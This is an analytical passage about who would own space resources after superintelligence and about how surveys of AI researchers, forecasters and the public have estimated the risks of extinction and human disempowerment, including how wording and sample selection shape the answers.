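Almost all the matter and energy that superintelligence could eventually use is beyond Earth, and nobody owns it now. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that grabbed the rest of the solar system's resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. A dividend based on Earth's economy would then be a tiny share of the total.

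Existing law is a weak safeguard. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate territory in space or claim sovereignty over it, but Steer, in *Why current space race could turn fatal*, says it is best read as a constitution that still needs detailed rules. The 1979 Moon Agreement goes further and calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind". Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon* (2026) reports that only 18 countries have ratified it, and argues that nobody would invest in mining an asteroid if other countries could demand the profits. That concern is reasonable for human investors, who need a reward for risking their money, but it would matter less if machines could mine asteroids cheaply and governments could pay for the first machines.

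On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed the right of American citizens to develop and settle the solar system under American law, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026). The proclamation provided no money and gave federal agencies no instructions, but it suggests that governments may not wait for a global agreement before making claims.

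Plan A discusses an agreement to allocate galaxies by auction, in an epilogue and a supplement on space. How fair this would be depends on what people bid with. If they used the wealth they already had, the auction would turn present inequality into property rights that could last for billions of years. If everyone got the same number of vouchers, they would start equal, but some would sell early and others would buy.

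*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue lets differences in wealth from before advanced AI become permanent property rights in space. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by the standards of 2026. The critic would be grateful for such a future, and ranks it among the best 5 per cent of the futures they expect, but doesn't think we should accept the permanent inequality. This is a good objection because governments could avoid that inequality by leasing territory for a fixed period or limiting how much one person can hold. These rules would be much easier to adopt before anyone owned a galaxy.

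Owners would also face some limits on what they could do with their territory. The supplement discusses torture and slavery, and says superintelligent AIs may have to help define these terms precisely. That seems sensible for unfamiliar kinds of minds, but it would let AIs decide part of the law that binds human owners.

Enforcing any of this over such distances would be extremely difficult. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* imagines a bargain between Earl and Andy, who live so far apart that Earl will have kept his side of the bargain for two million years before he can respond to Andy's cheating. If Earl stopped then, it would hardly punish Andy, who would already have gained a great deal. Taxes for shared purposes, such as defence against aliens, would be hard to collect for similar reasons. The supplement suggests attaching conditions to every probe sent to settle another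 part of space, and Forethought develops this into the idea of putting a superintelligent guard on each one.

The conditions would need to be right before the probes left. If a probe travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a correction sent a century after launch would take about 9,900 years to reach it.

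## How AI researchers have judged these outcomes

Most estimates so far have come from a few people who have written about these futures for years. Surveys cover a much wider group of AI researchers, but their organisers usually combine human extinction and permanent loss of power in a single question and rarely ask who would own things or make decisions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024 to the latest survey. All 1,580 had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It received replies from 2,052 people, about 10 per cent, and removed those it had invited by mistake.

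Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. The mean is higher because some people gave very large figures. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

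| Round | People in the sample | Median probability of the worst outcomes | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question. In that round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers split a probability of 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. The median was 20 per cent for "extremely good" and 5 per cent for "extremely bad", which had human extinction as its example.

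The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few people changing their answers can double the median. If 49 per cent answer 10 or more and the rest answer 5, the median is 5, but if 51 per cent answer 10 or more, it is 10.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed in the 2023 round thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But many respondents were very unsure. Among the optimists, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

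AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which is not quite superintelligence. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. So researchers who expected high-level machine intelligence in 2047 might not expect superintelligence until the 2070s, and their answers about catastrophe may partly concern the years in between.

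AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69 and 72 per cent thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent thought the same about very powerful AI with the wrong goals.

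On this evidence, more AI researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about AI taking over. However, their levels of concern are not estimates of probability. A researcher might be extremely concerned about false information because it is already common, and less concerned about a takeover that would be far worse but seems unlikely by 2054.

The respondents also disagreed about the pace of AI development. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

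### Earlier and smaller surveys

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reported a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013. Respondents thought AI would probably reach human ability by 2040 to 2050, and gave it a 90 per cent chance of doing so by 2075. They put the chance of superintelligence at 10 per cent within two years of AI reaching human ability, and 75 per cent within 30 years.

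Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave an average probability of 18 per cent to an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. That is almost exactly the mean AI Impacts found in 2024, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the average depended on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave 24 per cent, while respondents from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI gave 8 per cent.

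A single probability of catastrophe also hides which catastrophe people have in mind. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett looked into this in a survey published in 2021. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to imagine that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then judge how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause:

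- a single superintelligent AI takes control
- many AIs that seek influence gradually gain it and push humans aside
- society pursues goals that are easy to measure until people can no longer steer it
- AI causes or worsens a devastating war
- people misuse AI in some other way.

The surveyed researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. The survey was small, but its respondents work on AI risk professionally, so unfamiliarity with the question probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Tom Davidson likewise disagrees with *Gradual Disempowerment* about how likely a gradual loss of influence is. The survey does not show how likely any catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume that one had happened.

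In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts took part. They estimated that, without more safeguards, AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm in the next five years, and they listed AI-enabled centralisation of power among the major risks.

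This 10 per cent is not comparable with AI Impacts' figure, because the study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage, so an event can reach that threshold without disempowering humanity. The experts' worry about centralised power is closer to the subject here, but the 10 per cent is not an estimate of how likely centralised power is.

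The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events). It has asked them how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian, which is closer to a measure of political power. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert and superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same. But if AI progress is rapid, the experts saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040.

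That is a high figure for countries that have mostly been stable democracies for decades. But it concerns which humans have power rather than whether humans have it, and the index might miss a gradual loss of human influence in a country that kept holding free elections.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 9.7 per cent expected an extremely negative effect. About 6 per cent, or roughly six people, thought superintelligence already existed. The poll is too small to show much more than that researchers still disagree about the basics.

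### How much the wording matters

One of AI Impacts' three versions of the extinction question was about catastrophe caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer to it was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the general version. But any catastrophe caused by a failure to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one. AI Impacts gave the versions to different people at random, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely, as it did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland.

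The way a question is asked affects answers about timing even more. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and others how likely it was after a fixed number of years. The first group's answers implied 17 years and the second group's 34. In the 2024 round, researchers put the automation of all *occupations* 56 years later than when machines could do all *tasks*, though an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks.

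Readers can also mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says the institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress until critics pointed out the mistake. The figure is a forecast of panellists' opinions, so multiplying it by the 25 per cent chance of two more authoritarian countries would give a meaningless result.

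For anyone interested in resources, the biggest problem with the wording is that it combines extinction with disempowerment. Two researchers could both answer 10 per cent even if one thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that everybody dies and a 1 per cent chance that people survive without power, while the other thinks the reverse. They would want quite different precautions.

The word "similarly" makes this worse because respondents have to decide whether a comfortable, powerless life like the pensioner's is as severe as extinction. Someone who is certain that AIs will run everything could answer zero because they expect to enjoy it. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that some researchers might even consider severe disempowerment good, which is close to what Sutton and de Garis believe. So the question doesn't establish a lower or upper limit on how many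 researchers expect humans to lose influence.

### Who answers

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 took part. The response rate was higher in 2023, at 15 per cent, but a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have bothered to open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports criticism of how AI Impacts framed its questions and of its links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI.

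AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to part of the concern that its survey attracted people already worried about AI. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to questions about extinction. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about that impact, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent, a figure that enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't explain.

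The possibility that sceptics chose not to respond is harder to rule out. Grace knows of a few who did so, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10 per cent of non-respondents, though she doubts it. Suppose that was true in both years, that these sceptics would all have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The true median would then be roughly the answer now at the 45th percentile. In 2023 that answer was still 5 per cent. In 2024 it would be below 10 per cent, because 49 per cent of respondents across the three versions gave less than 10 per cent. The finding that a typical researcher sees at least a 5 per cent risk therefore looks fairly solid, but a small bias could account for the rise to 10 per cent.

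The surveys may also be biased in other directions. AI Impacts recruits participants through their publications, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish less than they used to, so the researchers who know the newest systems best are probably underrepresented. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

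Self-selected audiences give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. People who choose to attend an event about extinction risk are presumably more worried about it than people who don't. The wording and two more years of AI progress may also account for some of the difference.

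Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are overrepresented, all of which Palisade acknowledges. The interviews help explain why some insiders are worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many are.

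### Whether anyone could know

Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would be of little use if they had no special knowledge of the outcomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has such knowledge. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the physics of orbits. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement, and expressing them as percentages makes them look more scientific than they are.

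Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters' track records can't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. An event would rarely happen whether its chance was 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, so it would take a huge number of similar events to find out which forecaster was better, and humanity can go extinct only once. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Survival would disprove a prediction that everyone will be dead in ten years, but not a prediction that this has a 10 per cent chance of happening, which already implies that survival is likely.

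Disagreement among forecasters supports the objection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, the estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Answers that differ by a factor of nearly 400,000 cannot all be even roughly accurate estimates of the same risk.

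Researchers' record on smaller questions isn't reassuring. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI development. Those factors include most of what would decide who controls resources, such as courts, taxes and wars.

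We will at least be able to score forecasts on newer questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. We will know in a few years which group was closest, but being right about software would be only slight evidence that a group is also right about whether voters will keep control of an AI-run government.

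Grace's best reply is that decisions about AI already depend on guesses. A government that lets companies build ever more capable systems is betting that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it estimates that risk. If nobody has a reliable model, she would rather have the stated guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also points out that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the surveys refute this even if the forecasts are inaccurate.

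Both sides seem right about different uses of the numbers. The surveys are too imprecise to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one, so no policy should depend on that difference. But anyone who claims to be certain that the risk is negligible has to explain why so many people in the field disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't support that certainty, because a confident forecast of safety requires special knowledge as much as a forecast of doom does.

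A low figure can also reflect how much researchers think about a risk rather than how likely they think it is. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Half of them could still put the risk at 10 per cent if asked, just as most drivers would admit that they might die in a crash but don't name it as their main worry.

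### What the public wants

When *Life 3.0* came out, the Future of Life Institute asked readers on its website what kind of future they would like, including whether humans or machines should be in control. The survey measured preferences, so it provides no evidence about what will happen. It doesn't represent the public very well, because people who seek out a questionnaire about superintelligence are unusual. An answer in favor of human control also leaves open which humans would have it.

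Pollsters have since used proper samples, though mostly to ask about risk. In September 2026 the research firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certainly would, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The poll took place the week after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, so some of the alarm may have been temporary.

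The public is also more pessimistic than experts about AI's ordinary effects. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. This matters for any arrangement that needs voters' support, because people who expect nothing good from AI might prefer a ban to a share of its profits, whatever the experts recommend.

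### Questions nobody asked

None of these surveys asked researchers to estimate how much humans would own, whether governments would still respond to them, or whether they could take back control. Some questions came close:

| Subject | Nearest question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | How much concern is due to inequality, or to automation that leaves most people economically powerless | What share of the world's wealth humans would hold, which humans would hold it, and whether AIs could own property |
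| Political influence | How much concern is due to authoritarian rulers, or to AIs with the wrong goals that reduce the human role in decisions; how many large economies will be authoritarian by 2040 | Whether elected governments would still do what voters want |
| Reversibility | The chance of "permanent" disempowerment | Who could reverse a loss of control, at what cost and until when; how likely a temporary loss is |

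The second row includes a question about humans making fewer decisions, but AI Impacts asked it only about AIs with the wrong goals. Researchers therefore had no way to express a worry about people handing nearly everything to well-behaved AIs, which is the case *Gradual Disempowerment* is about.

AI Impacts could easily ask better questions. It could split its main question in two, so that one group of respondents estimates the chance of extinction and another the chance that people survive but permanently lose influence. It could describe a world in which AIs make most investment decisions and ask how likely it is that a majority of voters could change this within ten years. It could also ask what percentage of wealth humans will own thirty years after machines can do every task, with separate figures for the richest 1 per cent and everyone else.

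AI researchers may not be the best people to answer all of these questions. They know more than most people about whether a system will follow instructions. But some of the questions are closer to the work of lawyers, economists and political scientists, such as whether a court would enforce a pensioner's claim against a company run by AIs, or whether a parliament would keep paying citizens it no longer taxes. The large surveys recruit almost exclusively from AI conferences.
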